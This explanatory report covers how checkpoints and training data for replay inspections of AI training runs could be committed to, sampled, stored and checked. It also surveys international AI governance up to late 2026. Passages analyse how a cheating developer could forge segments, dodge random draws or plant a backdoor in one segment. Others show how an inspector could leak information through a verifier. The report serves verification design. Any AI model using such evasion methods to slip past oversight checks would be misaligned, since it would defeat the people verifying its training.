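# Custody, Escrow and Verified Destruction of the Checkpoints and Data Used to Replay AI Training

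## What a replay inspection has to hold, and what each side fears

In a replay inspection, an inspector checks how an organisation trained an AI model by repeating a few short pieces of the training and comparing the results with what the organisation declared. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in a long series of small steps, each using a batch of training data. Large developers save the state of a run at intervals in files called checkpoints, mainly so that they can resume after a hardware fault. An inspector who has two consecutive checkpoints and the training data used between them can rerun that part of the training and check whether the first declared checkpoint leads to the second.

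Interest in replay comes from proposed rules on AI development that rival companies or governments would want to check for themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists properties such rules might cover, including the total computing power used to train a model, the contents of its training data and the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, a method in which the model learns from rewards. An inspector cannot determine these from the finished weights and so needs a record of the training run. The developer counts the files in that record among its most valuable secrets. Somebody has to hold copies of them, show that they match the originals and destroy the copies after the inspection. The AI schemes for this are still proposals and early prototypes, and much of the practical evidence on custody comes from other fields, such as arms control and evidence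 handling.

### How a replay works

A replay inspection involves a developer and an inspector. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, together with its government where a treaty applies. The inspector checks the declaration and could be a rival state, an international body or an auditor. Research papers usually call the developer the Prover and the inspector the Verifier.

The developer declares a training run and saves checkpoints at agreed intervals during the run. The steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment, and the data used in those steps is the segment's data shard. The developer hands over commitments for these files. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. Later the inspector picks some segments at random, and the developer must produce the files behind the commitments. A machine loads the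 starting checkpoint, runs the same number of steps on the data shard in its original order, and produces its own end state.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a scheme for checking the training runs that scientists submit. For each segment of a run, the scientist records the checkpoint at the start, the index numbers of the data batches and the weights at the end. The choice of segments depends on a random value, such as the hash of the next block on a shared ledger. That value does not exist until the commitment is in place, so the scientist cannot predict which segments will be chosen.

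The comparison at the end cannot demand an exact match. Small hardware-level differences make two repetitions of the same steps drift apart, as Shavit points out, so the inspector measures a distance. *SciCheck* sets the gap between the replayed and the declared end weights against the distance that the weights travelled over the segment:

error = ‖replayed end − declared end‖ / ‖declared end − start‖

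An error of 0.01 means the replay missed its target by one per cent of the distance covered. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) defines a reproducible segment in much the same way. It reserves replay for a small subset of segments, because replaying the whole run would take as much computing as the run itself, and proposes checks that take less computing for every segment.

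A successful replay is good evidence about one segment, but not proof. Shavit notes that researchers have already found ways to get forged training histories past the original version of the test. Replay also covers only the runs that a developer declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task with its own methods. Shavit proposes connecting the two by having AI chips record fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments. The developer would then have to account for each fingerprint with a matching training history.

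### The files behind one segment

An inspector needs four things to replay a segment. The table lists their sizes for a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (weights), explained below.

| Item | Contents | Size | Why the developer guards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting training state | Weights, optimizer values, random-number state | 12 TB | It contains the model, in a form from which training can continue |
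| Data shard | The training examples, in order | About 40 GB | It shows what the developer trained on, and may hold private or licensed material |
| Code and settings | Training program, hyperparameters, software versions | Small | They contain the developer's methods |
| Declared end state | Weights after the last step, or the full training state | 4 TB or 12 TB | It is a later version of the same model |

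The optimizer values in the first row are easy to overlook. The optimizer is the part of the training program that sets how far to move each weight, and common ones such as Adam keep running averages from earlier steps. An inspector with the weights but not these averages would start the replay from a different state than the original run, so an honest developer could fail the test. Shavit therefore includes the optimizer state in what a developer should save.

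The developer can publish the commitments, since they reveal nothing useful about the files. Batch index numbers and random seeds also reveal little without the data. Nearly everything else is confidential, including the source code, which Shavit expects some developers to refuse to show directly.

The sizes here are round numbers for illustration and describe no actual model. Running a one-trillion-parameter model requires only its weights, which take up 2 TB at 16 bits each. Its training state takes up about 12 TB, with 4 TB for the weights, now stored as 32-bit numbers, and 8 TB for the two 32-bit values the optimizer keeps for each weight. The random-number state adds almost nothing. A developer that saves a checkpoint every hour for 100 days has 2,400 segments and about 28.8 petabytes (PB) of checkpoints. The first state needs no file of its own if the developer generates the initial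 weights from a known random generator and a short seed, as Shavit recommends.

The data is far smaller. If the run consumes 24 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), one hour's shard holds 10 billion of them. At four bytes per token, that is 40 GB, which would fit on a memory stick.

A 100-gigabit-per-second link working at full speed would carry the whole archive in just under 27 days but a single training state in 16 minutes. The archive's size therefore protects it to some extent but does little to protect any one checkpoint. A facility with one per cent of the original chips would need roughly 100 hours to replay a one-hour segment, assuming that it had enough memory to hold the state and ran as efficiently, so the copies would stay there for days. The replay would also create a new end state that is nearly the same model as the declared one and just as secret,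 so whoever destroys the inspection copies has to destroy that as well.

The overhead of such a system includes storage, pauses for saving checkpoints, and computing for the replays. Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. *SciCheck* saves space by drawing its segments at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), after which the scientist deletes the unselected checkpoints. In the example, a draw once a day would leave 24 checkpoints, or 288 TB, on disk at a time, plus the selected ones. Nobody can go back to the deleted segments, however. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for keeping the records available, because a cheater would then have to anticipate what future analysis software might find.

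### What the inspector fears

The inspector worries that a developer that broke a rule will hand over a different starting checkpoint or data shard from the one it used, such as a shard without the forbidden material. To pass, the substitute has to fit the declared end state, and constructing one may be hard. But Shavit assumes an opponent with more resources than earlier work did. This opponent knows the true history because it carried out the run, and it may be willing to use more computing for the forgery than for the original training. A developer could also mislead the inspector with genuine files by reporting one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one stopped. The rule about starting from a known random seed is meant to prevent this.

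A simpler trick is to lose files. If inspectors accepted disk failures as an excuse, a developer would need only to lose the right segments out of 2,400. Cankaya therefore counts a challenge as failed if the file is missing or does not match its commitment. He treats a replay that fails to reproduce the declared output only as grounds for investigation, since a technical fault could also explain it. Under these rules, an honest developer has to keep petabytes of files intact for months and would fail an inspection over one damaged file. In practice, some procedure for honest losses seems unavoidable, such as keeping spare copies or promptly reporting disk failures.

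### What the developer fears

The developer fears that the inspector will leave with a copy. A thief could run the model with just the 2 TB version of the weights rather than the full 12 TB training state, though the optimizer values would help it continue the training. In Cankaya's worst case, the inspector is an alliance of a government and its domestic companies trying to steal the developer's weights, code and training data. His worst case for the developer's side is a government and all its companies working together to break the agreement unnoticed.

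An inspector could steal information without copying whole files. Even if the inspector's machine reports only "match" or "no match", it could pass one bit to its owner by deliberately giving a wrong answer. One bit is useless for copying weights, but it can answer a yes-or-no question about a shard's contents. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many wrong answers they will tolerate before they suspect an attack.

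The two fears lead to conflicting custody rules. An inspector worried about substitution would like copies placed outside the developer's control early and kept there for a long time. A developer worried about theft would like as few copies as possible, kept on its own premises for as short a time as possible. The main arrangements (the developer keeps the files, a third party holds them in escrow, or both sides run a joint facility) divide the risk differently. Late discovery is also worse for the developer, which cannot get its secret back after a theft, whereas an inspector that learns of a substitution a year late can still act on it.

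### The covert adversary

Protecting files against a hostile state that will try anything, openly and repeatedly, is probably hopeless over the years that an agreement might last. Most designs assume a more cautious opponent. Shavit and Cankaya both use the idea of a "covert adversary", which Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: a party that would gain from cheating, but cheats only if it expects to escape detection. Such a party holds back when

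probability of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating.

If the loss from exposure would be ten times the gain from cheating, any detection rate above one in ten is enough to deter it. Repetition also favors the defender, since a party that runs a 5% risk of exposure on each of 50 independent occasions has about a 92% chance of being exposed at least once.

This lowers the standard for custody from prevention to detection. A container doesn't have to be impossible to open, as long as opening it leaves a mark that the other side will find. The inspector can examine only some of the segments if the developer cannot predict which ones. Refusing to cooperate doesn't help the developer either, because Shavit treats refusal itself as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

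Cankaya discusses two of the assumption's weak points. An attacker can rehearse on a replica of the system and then use only methods that have worked reliably there. And a faulty memory chip can produce the same failed hash as a forged file. If cheaters can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, the deterrent weakens, and if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation, false alarms cause the agreement to collapse. Cankaya asks for testing beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and for agreed steps of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice, but he doesn't specify those steps.

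Substituting a file can leave a mismatch for the other side to find, but copying one leaves the original unchanged, so the probability of detection may be close to zero unless someone controls the machines and the exits. The assumption also fails when a party no longer cares about exposure. A state about to leave an agreement might decide that a rival's best model is worth an open breach.

### From Shavit's proposal to the 2026 designs

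Replay is based on Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let the trainer of a model prove that the model was its own. Shavit adapted it to check whether trainers follow rules, which makes the trainer the party under suspicion. Most later custody schemes follow his outline, in which the developer first gives the inspector only hashes and later supplies the files inside a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

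Later overviews placed replay within larger systems and described its difficulties. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include partially re-running declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and call that infrastructure "a tall order". They expect most of the mechanisms they survey to need years of research. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, and use replay to check that declared work is genuine. They also note that small trusted clusters still need to be built, and caution that many of the technologies have never been stress-tested.

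Some work from 2026 does without a machine that both sides trust. Cankaya proposes putting each party's own trusted computers, along with a third party's, in an isolated room inside the developer's facility. All of them do the same work, and nothing leaves the room until their answers agree. The files never leave the site, even in encrypted form. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes a similar approach to hashing the data that enters and leaves a cluster. It still describes treaties as a future possibility.

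Other work applies checks of training runs that take little compute to civilian settings, which are much less hostile. *SciCheck* is for researchers checking one another. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a public leaderboard to which people stream their training runs. A website that everyone trusts verifies the runs and looks up the data hashes in a central collection of known texts. These schemes help to show that the mechanics can work, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a rival government holds the files.

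Most treaty designs still do not include replay. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI computing. Three include re-running declared work, and seven include on-site inspectors.

### Political status in late 2026

Public reporting up to late November 2026 describes no agreed body with the power to demand training checkpoints, and no facility for replaying them. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have started to talk about AI, but not about these inspections. In September they agreed to hold what the American side calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents and expected to exchange practices for testing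 models before release. His remarks, as carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), do not mention inspections.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. The agreement appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A replay inspection would require a government to let a foreign party examine material from its country's leading models, which is far more than either government has accepted so far.

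Other countries have gone further on paper. In July, 29 of them signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). In October about 400 scientists proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents (Report.az, 2026, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, citing Reuters). The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on AI for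 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the division of responsibilities and the power to enforce them as still unsettled.

The nearest thing to an inspector in the United States is the external auditor in the White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, names no supervising agency and sets no technical standards for what the auditor must test, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, so each company would decide whether an auditor ever handles a checkpoint. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and gives as an example its pause in training and evaluating its most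 capable models in September.

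## Committing to checkpoints and data before the inspection

A replay inspection may take place months after the training, when the developer has had plenty of time to alter its files. The developer therefore has to fix their contents during the run, before anyone knows which files the inspector will ask for. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of each checkpoint and each data shard.
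2. It combines the hashes into a tree with a single hash at the top, the Merkle root.
3. It lodges the root with a witness who records the date.
4. After that date, the two sides draw some segments at random, from a source that neither could predict.
5. The developer produces the files for those segments, and a machine checks them against the root before replaying them.

The developer has to lodge the root before the segments are drawn. Otherwise it could prepare genuine files for the drawn segments and falsify the rest. Berghoff (2020) warns in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* that if the list of segments is known in advance, a cheater can hide malicious changes without any risk.

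### From many files to one root

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte value. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value. A developer that has handed over the 32-byte hash of a 12 TB training state cannot later pass off another file as the original.

A run with thousands of files would have thousands of hashes, which a Merkle tree reduces to one. The diagram shows a tree for four files from the start of a run: the first checkpoint (A), the first data shard (B), the second checkpoint (C) and the second data shard (D). H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end.

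```
                root = H(P ‖ Q)
               /               \
       P = H(a ‖ b)         Q = H(c ‖ d)
        /       \            /       \
   a = H(A)  b = H(B)   c = H(C)  d = H(D)
```

Suppose the inspector asks for C. The developer supplies C and two hashes, d and P. The checking machine hashes C to get c, hashes c and d together to get Q, and hashes P and Q together to get the root. If the result equals the root the witness holds, C is the file the developer committed to. Files A, B and D stay with the developer. In the example run from the previous section, with 2,400 hourly segments and about 4,800 files, the developer would supply 13 hashes (416 bytes) with any single file.

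Berghoff, at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, designed a tree of this kind for neural networks to expose attackers who slip malicious examples into training data. The tree covers the network's architecture, the optimisation method, the random seeds and other settings, along with a numbered list of hashes of the training examples. For each checkpoint, it adds the number of steps so far, the weights, any optimizer values and the index numbers of the examples used before the next checkpoint. The developer then signs the root. If the developer later changed a setting or the weights, the recomputed root would no longer match the signed one.

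The tree works only if both sides agree on how to write the files, because the same weights stored in a different order have a different hash. Berghoff therefore records the order of the weights in the tree and calls for a standard list of contents.

A hash tree can also split one large checkpoint into blocks, so that many devices can hash it at once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that twelve hashing circuits, taking up about 13% of a programmable chip that costs roughly $4,000, could process 410 gigabits per second. At that speed, hashing a 12 TB training state would take about four minutes.

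Each checkpoint needs only one place in the tree, even though it ends one segment and begins the next. *SciCheck* records each segment's start and end separately, and points out that its protocol doesn't require one segment's end to match the next segment's start. A scientist could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. *SciCheck* suggests checking that each end matches the next start and that the last end matches the submitted model. The verifier needs only the hashes to do this.

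### Recording the date

A root shows only that the files have not changed since the developer submitted the root. If the developer submitted a single root at the end of the run, it could spend the whole run breaking the rules and writing a false record of compliance to replace the real one. Submitting a root every hour would leave it much less time to do this.

The proposals use different witnesses. In *SciCheck*, the scientist posts a root to a shared ledger after each epoch, although the experiments did not include a working ledger. Shavit suggests that chips could sign hashes of the weights in their memory and send them to a server that the inspector trusts. Each chip would wait for the server's acknowledgement before continuing. In Cankaya's proposal, both parties store the hashes and record when they arrived. Commercial services, such as DigiCert's, sign a hash together with the time.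 An outside witness would help in a dispute, because the inspector's note of the arrival time is unlikely to convince anyone who suspects the inspector.

The developer might also stop a root from reaching the witness. Cankaya asks whether the devices that record the hashes should sign a tree that grows with each new entry (a "Merkle mountain range"), so that a missing entry would be detectable.

Shavit goes further and proposes that the developer commit to the hyperparameters and training batches before the run begins. The developer does not yet know how the weights will develop or when a chip will record them, so it cannot prepare a false history that leads to the recorded weights. He notes that it is unclear how to do this for reinforcement learning, where some of the data is generated during the run. The best a developer could do there is probably to commit to each segment's data as soon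 as the segment ends.

Early commitment also makes the developer fix its history before it knows how the inspector will test it, so the inspector can keep some tests secret. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### Why a plain hash can leak

Although a file cannot be recovered from its hash, anyone who guesses the file can confirm the guess by hashing it. Suppose the developer commits to each training document separately, as in Berghoff's numbered list. An inspector could hash a million documents it already has and compare the results with the developer's hashes. At 10 KB per document, that is 10 GB of text, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a minute. Each match would show the inspector, before any inspection took place, that the developer had trained on that document. Berghoff's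 statement that hashes from inside the tree do not leak information about the data is therefore true only of data that the inspector cannot guess.

A single hash for a whole data shard is much harder to attack, because the inspector would have to guess all 10 billion tokens in the right order. But the developer could not then show that one document belongs to the shard without producing the rest. New weights are also impossible to guess, but an inspector could test whether the developer had started from a published model, since anyone can download and hash that model's files.

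Short records are the easiest to recover from their hashes by guessing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers this attack on hashes of a model's outputs, assuming an attacker with a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second, or about 5.2 × 10²⁰ per month. In a month, this attacker could try every possible sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000. If only about 1,000 tokens can plausibly follow each one, the attacker could try all plausible sequences of almost seven tokens. Some training examples, such as a one-word label or a rating, are just as short.

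The standard remedy is a salt, which is a secret random value that the developer adds to the file before hashing:

commitment = H(salt ‖ file)

The inspector can still guess the file, but cannot test the guess without the salt, and trying every possible value of a 256-bit salt is infeasible. If the file is drawn for inspection, the developer supplies both the file and its salt, and the machine repeats the calculation. The salt doesn't let the developer substitute another file, because that would require finding a different file and salt with the same hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that details such as timestamps give the same protection if they are part of the hashed content and the inspector does not know them. A salt works even when the rest of the content is predictable.

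Every file needs its own salt. If all the files shared one, the inspector might learn it from the first file and then test guesses against the others. The developer can avoid storing thousands of salts by calculating each one from a single secret key and the file's position in the tree. It has to protect that key as carefully as the files, because without its salt, a file can't be matched to its commitment.

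Salting also blocks legitimate searches. The leaderboard in *Training Witnesses* can look up data hashes only if they have no secret salts or the website knows the salts. An inspector looking for forbidden material in data with salted hashes would have to search the data itself, inside the isolated room where the replay happens.

### A draw that nobody can predict

Neither side should choose the segments alone. The developer would avoid the false ones, and an inspector could always ask for the last checkpoint, which is usually the most valuable. *SciCheck* uses the hash of the ledger's next block to select the segments.

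Two parties without a ledger can use a coin-flip protocol. Each picks a random number and commits to it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses this protocol to overwrite parts of network traffic in which someone could hide a message, and it would work equally well for drawing segments. The party who reveals second can see the result first and refuse to continue, so the rules would have to treat such a refusal as a failed inspection.

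Calculating the draw from the Merkle root would be simpler but unsafe. The developer, who can compute the root in private, could change the salt on one small file, see which segments the new root selects, and repeat until the draw misses all the false ones. If each draw had a 96% chance of finding a false segment, this would take about 25 attempts on average, each lasting a fraction of a second.

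### How many segments to draw

Berghoff gives a formula for the chance that a cheater escapes. If a run has m segments, the developer has falsified a of them and the inspector checks v at random, then

probability of escape = (1 − a/m) × (1 − a/(m−1)) × … × (1 − a/(m−v+1)) ≈ (1 − a/m)^v

Suppose that 24 of the 2,400 segments in the example run are false, or one day of training out of 100. A draw of 300 segments has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. In Berghoff's own example, only 50 of 2,500 segments are checked and 5 are false, so the cheater escapes about 90% of the time.

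The table shows what different draws would require in the example run and how likely each would be to find at least one false segment.

| Segments drawn | Starting states to produce | Share of the run to replay | 1 false segment | 24 false segments | 240 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.36 PB | 1.25% | 1.25% | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 1.2 PB | 4.2% | 4.2% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 3.6 PB | 12.5% | 12.5% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

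The 300 starting states add up to 3.6 PB, and the declared end weights could add 1.2 PB. Computing is probably a bigger obstacle than storage. Replaying 300 segments takes one eighth of the original run's computing, so a facility with one per cent of the original chips would need about 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 3,200 random challenges detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however many records there are. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in the example. For a detection rate of about 95%, the number of draws multiplied by the false share has to be about three, as it is for 300 draws at 1% and 3,200 draws at 0.1%. But each record in the paper is a small piece of network traffic, so checking several thousand takes little work. The example run has fewer than 3,200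 segments, and the inspector has to replay each one drawn. If only two segments were false, the inspector would have to replay about 1,860, or 78% of the run, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Fewer draws may be enough against a covert adversary. Thirty draws have a 26% chance of exposing a day of false training. That would deter a developer that stands to lose more than about four times as much from exposure as it would gain by cheating. The replay would take 1.25% of the original computing.

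Shorter segments also reduce the amount of replay needed. With a checkpoint every six minutes, the example run would have 24,000 segments, and a day of false training would make up 240 of them. A random draw of 300 segments would still include at least one false segment with about 95% probability, but would require only a tenth as much replay. The developer would, however, have to write and hash 12 TB every six minutes.

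A cheater could violate the assumptions behind these percentages. Berghoff points out that a developer could report an average number of steps for one segment while running many more on forbidden data, hiding a large amount of training in a single false segment. He suggests sampling segments more often if their weights moved unusually far, but a cheater could spread the movement out by falsifying the neighbouring checkpoints. Hourly dated roots would help by limiting the extra steps to what the developer's chips, including any undeclared ones, can compute in an hour.

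Some cheating may also require tampering with only one segment. *SciCheck* mentions a scientist who does this to plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. In its experiments, a draw of ten segments would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of including that segment.

The formula also assumes that every false segment drawn fails the replay. *SciCheck* tested this on small networks by fabricating part of each run and drawing ten segments. When 10% of each run was fabricated, the formula allowed at most 35% of the runs to pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the network. On the worst network, 22 runs passed. In 21 of them the draw had missed every fabricated segment, mostly through bad luck. In the other, the draw had included a partly fabricated segment in which 35 of the 50 steps were genuine. Its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65, which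 the verifier had set that high because replays of honest runs on this network varied so much. If a replay caught only half of the false segments drawn, the 96% in the example would fall to about 79%.

### Keeping the files

A commitment is of little use if the developer later loses the file, because the hash still shows that some file existed but can't be used to replay the training. Under Cankaya's rule, a missing or altered preimage fails the challenge, so even an honest developer could fail. If two of the 2,400 checkpoints in the example had become unreadable without anyone noticing, a draw of 300 would include at least one of them about 23% of the time.

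The agreement determines how long the developer must keep the files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes that the developer stores them for as long as the agreement requires, or for as long as the developer wants to be able to demonstrate compliance. Shavit expects the developer to keep training records until the inspector has examined them. Because the result of the replay may be disputed, a sensible minimum would be to keep the files until both sides have accepted it.

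Disk space should not be a serious obstacle. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the price of a 28 TB hard drive at about €500 in early 2026, so the drives for one copy of the example's 28.8 PB archive would cost roughly €510,000. The security risk is harder to accept, because the developer has to protect all 2,400 versions of the model in the archive from theft.

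*SciCheck* reduces both problems by drawing segments every epoch and deleting the checkpoints for the rest. This cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in its experiments. If this were done daily in the example, with an average of three segments drawn per day, the developer would finish the run with about 3.6 PB of starting states instead of 28.8 PB.

But drawing during the run gives the developer new information. If the two sides have fixed the total at 300 and the last of these comes up on day 95, the developer knows that nobody will check the remaining five days. *SciCheck* acknowledges that its detection formula holds only if the developer cannot see the draws before committing the whole run. It proposes giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones. In the example, a chance of one in eight per segment would select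 about 300 in total and would still find at least one of 24 false segments with 96% probability. The paper does not test this change. Its experiments chose all the segments at the start of each run, and its largest model had about 500,000 parameters, compared with about one trillion in the example.

After the deletions, an inspector who heard from a whistleblower about a violation on day 40 could replay only the few segments the draw had selected for that day. But the training data is small enough to keep in full. All the shards in the example total 96 TB, the size of eight hours of checkpoints, and an inspector could still search them for forbidden material after the checkpoints are deleted.

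### Testing whether a custodian still has a file

An inspector might want to find out before a challenge whether a file is missing. Cryptographers have studied this problem for cloud storage, where customers want to check that a company still holds their files without downloading them. In 2007, Ateniese and colleagues introduced provable data possession, and Juels and Kaliski proposed proofs of retrievability.

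Both methods test a random sample of the file. If a custodian has lost 1% of a file's blocks, a request for 460 random blocks has a 99% chance of including a missing one, whatever the file's size. For a 12 TB checkpoint split into 4 KB blocks, the custodian would read less than 2 MB. In provable data possession, the owner uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block before handing the file over. The custodian later combines the requested blocks and their tags into one short answer, which the owner can check without having the file.

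A sample will almost certainly miss the loss of a single block out of three billion, yet losing one block is enough to change the hash and fail an inspection. Proofs of retrievability therefore add an error-correcting code, redundant data that lets the owner repair small losses. Juels and Kaliski also encrypt the file and hide random check blocks in it, so that the custodian cannot tell which blocks it must keep to pass. A custodian that keeps passing very probably has enough of the file to reconstruct all of it.

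These methods would suit an outside custodian, because the developer could prepare the files and keep the key. They work poorly when the developer stores the files itself, because anyone who knows the secret key or the check blocks can produce correct answers without the file. The inspector could instead ask for random blocks and check them against a Merkle root, which needs no secret key. That would show the inspector pieces of the weights, so the check would have to run on an isolated machine that reports only whether the blocks matched.

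Neither method shows where the file is, because a custodian could fetch the blocks from somewhere else. Cankaya describes a timed test that might narrow down the location. The inspector asks a machine for part of the data it is supposed to hold and measures how quickly the answer arrives. A server's main memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast solid-state drive takes several microseconds. Fetching the data from another server's memory adds one or two microseconds. As far as he knows, nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

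### What a commitment cannot show

A commitment fixes a file's contents but does not show that they are genuine. A developer can commit to a fabricated checkpoint, or to a data shard it never used, and the hash will still match. Only a replay can expose this, and only if the affected segment is among those drawn. Berghoff stresses that even a successful check under his scheme confirms which data the developer used, not that the data is free of manipulation. Finding poisoned examples takes separate methods, which in 2020 he considered too unreliable, especially against sophisticated attacks.

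A commitment also cannot show how many copies exist. Every exact copy of a checkpoint has the same hash, so extra copies, including stolen ones, do not change the root.

It also cannot show that anyone has deleted a file. A custodian that answers a challenge correctly must have access to a copy, but one that fails to answer might have destroyed the file or be hiding it.

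## Leaving the copies with the developer

The simplest arrangement is to leave the files with the developer, who already has them. The inspector holds only the commitments, and the developer produces a file when the inspector issues a challenge. If the replay also takes place on the developer's site, no secret file has to leave it.

Cankaya has published the most detailed design of this kind. His working paper, dated June 2026, is a draft, and he invites readers to point out mistakes. Nobody has yet built the whole system. In his design, the replay takes place in an "auditing environment", an isolated room inside the developer's data centre.

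### The machines in the room

Cankaya thinks rival states are very unlikely to agree on a computer that both trust, because nobody can prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions. He therefore puts at least three small computer clusters in the room, one each for the developer, the inspector and a third party. The clusters come from different supply chains and share as little design and software as possible, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them.

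Optical splitters send the same input to every cluster. A splitter is a set of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of several. It has no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

In each cluster, a small, simple computer (the "instructor") holds the declared result and makes the final comparison, while ordinary AI chips (the "executor") do the heavy computing. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but not the declared result, because a tampered executor could otherwise return that result without doing the work. This lets each party use fast commercial chips that it doesn't fully trust.

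### A challenge, step by step

1. The inspector sends a list of hashes over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The developer monitors the link through splitters and would notice any light coming back.
2. The developer supplies the files behind those hashes, the settings needed to repeat the computation, and a manifest, which is its own list of what each hash covers.
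3. Each cluster hashes the files and checks them against the commitments and the manifest.
4. Each cluster repeats the computation.
5. Each cluster checks whether the work complied with the agreement, for instance by looking up the model on an approved list.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
7. The verdict leaves through a relay that the developer controls, and both sides receive a copy.

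The relay turns the light signal into an electrical one and back, then sends it on at fixed or random times. This removes any message that the inspector's machine might have hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to the inspector's machine, which checks that the developer hasn't changed the verdict. If the clusters find no problem, the verdict may contain only the challenged hashes. Otherwise, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

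Because all three clusters must agree before a verdict leaves the room, a developer that forged a segment can block a guilty verdict if its own cluster reports a match while the other two report a mismatch. The disagreement starts an investigation, however, and the developer would have to subvert both of the other clusters to obtain a clean verdict. The third cluster helps the investigators, because a disagreement between only two would not show which was wrong. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, a simplified account of the design that Cankaya reviewed in draft, suggests that a neutral party's computer could also assess how serious an apparent violation is.

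### What changes for a training segment

Cankaya illustrates these steps with an inference request, meaning one prompt to a finished model and the model's answer. Devices on the data centre's external links hash the traffic as it passes, and the inspector later challenges some of those hashes. A training segment differs from an inference request in several ways, shown here for the one-trillion-parameter example.

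| | Inference request | One-hour training segment |
|---|---|---|
| Files for the room | A short text and its settings, plus 2 TB of weights that can serve many challenges | 12 TB starting state, 40 GB data shard, code and 4 TB of declared end weights, different for each segment |
| Source of the hashes | Devices on the external links | The developer's own checkpoints and data |
| Computing per replay | Very little | One hour of the whole training cluster's work |
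| Expected result | Identical, if the developer logged its settings | Close to the declared weights, within a tolerance |

Each cluster needs its own copy of the inputs and produces its own end state. One segment could therefore put 84 TB of secret files in the room: three starting states (36 TB), three computed end states (36 TB) and three copies of the declared end weights (12 TB).

The computing is a bigger problem. Cankaya says the room could be as small as three server racks. If the original run used 100,000 chips, a rack of 72 chips would need about 58 days to replay one hour of it. Giving each party 1,000 chips would cut this to 100 hours, but the room would then hold 3,000 chips. Because every replay runs three times, a draw of 30 segments would take 3.75% of the original run's computing, and a draw of 300 would take 37.5%. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system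 that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the replays had to keep pace with the training, a draw of 300 would far exceed even the 10% limit.

Using clusters from separate suppliers also makes honest replays more likely to drift apart. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee replays stretches of training, allows for some drift even though it fixes the optimizer, batch order, random seeds and every other input. The clusters could compare verdicts instead of end states, but this fails when errors are close to the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.05 and three honest replays have errors of 0.048, 0.049 and 0.051, the first two pass and the third fails, so no verdict is released. All three clusters could use the same chip model as the original run, but they might then share a flaw.

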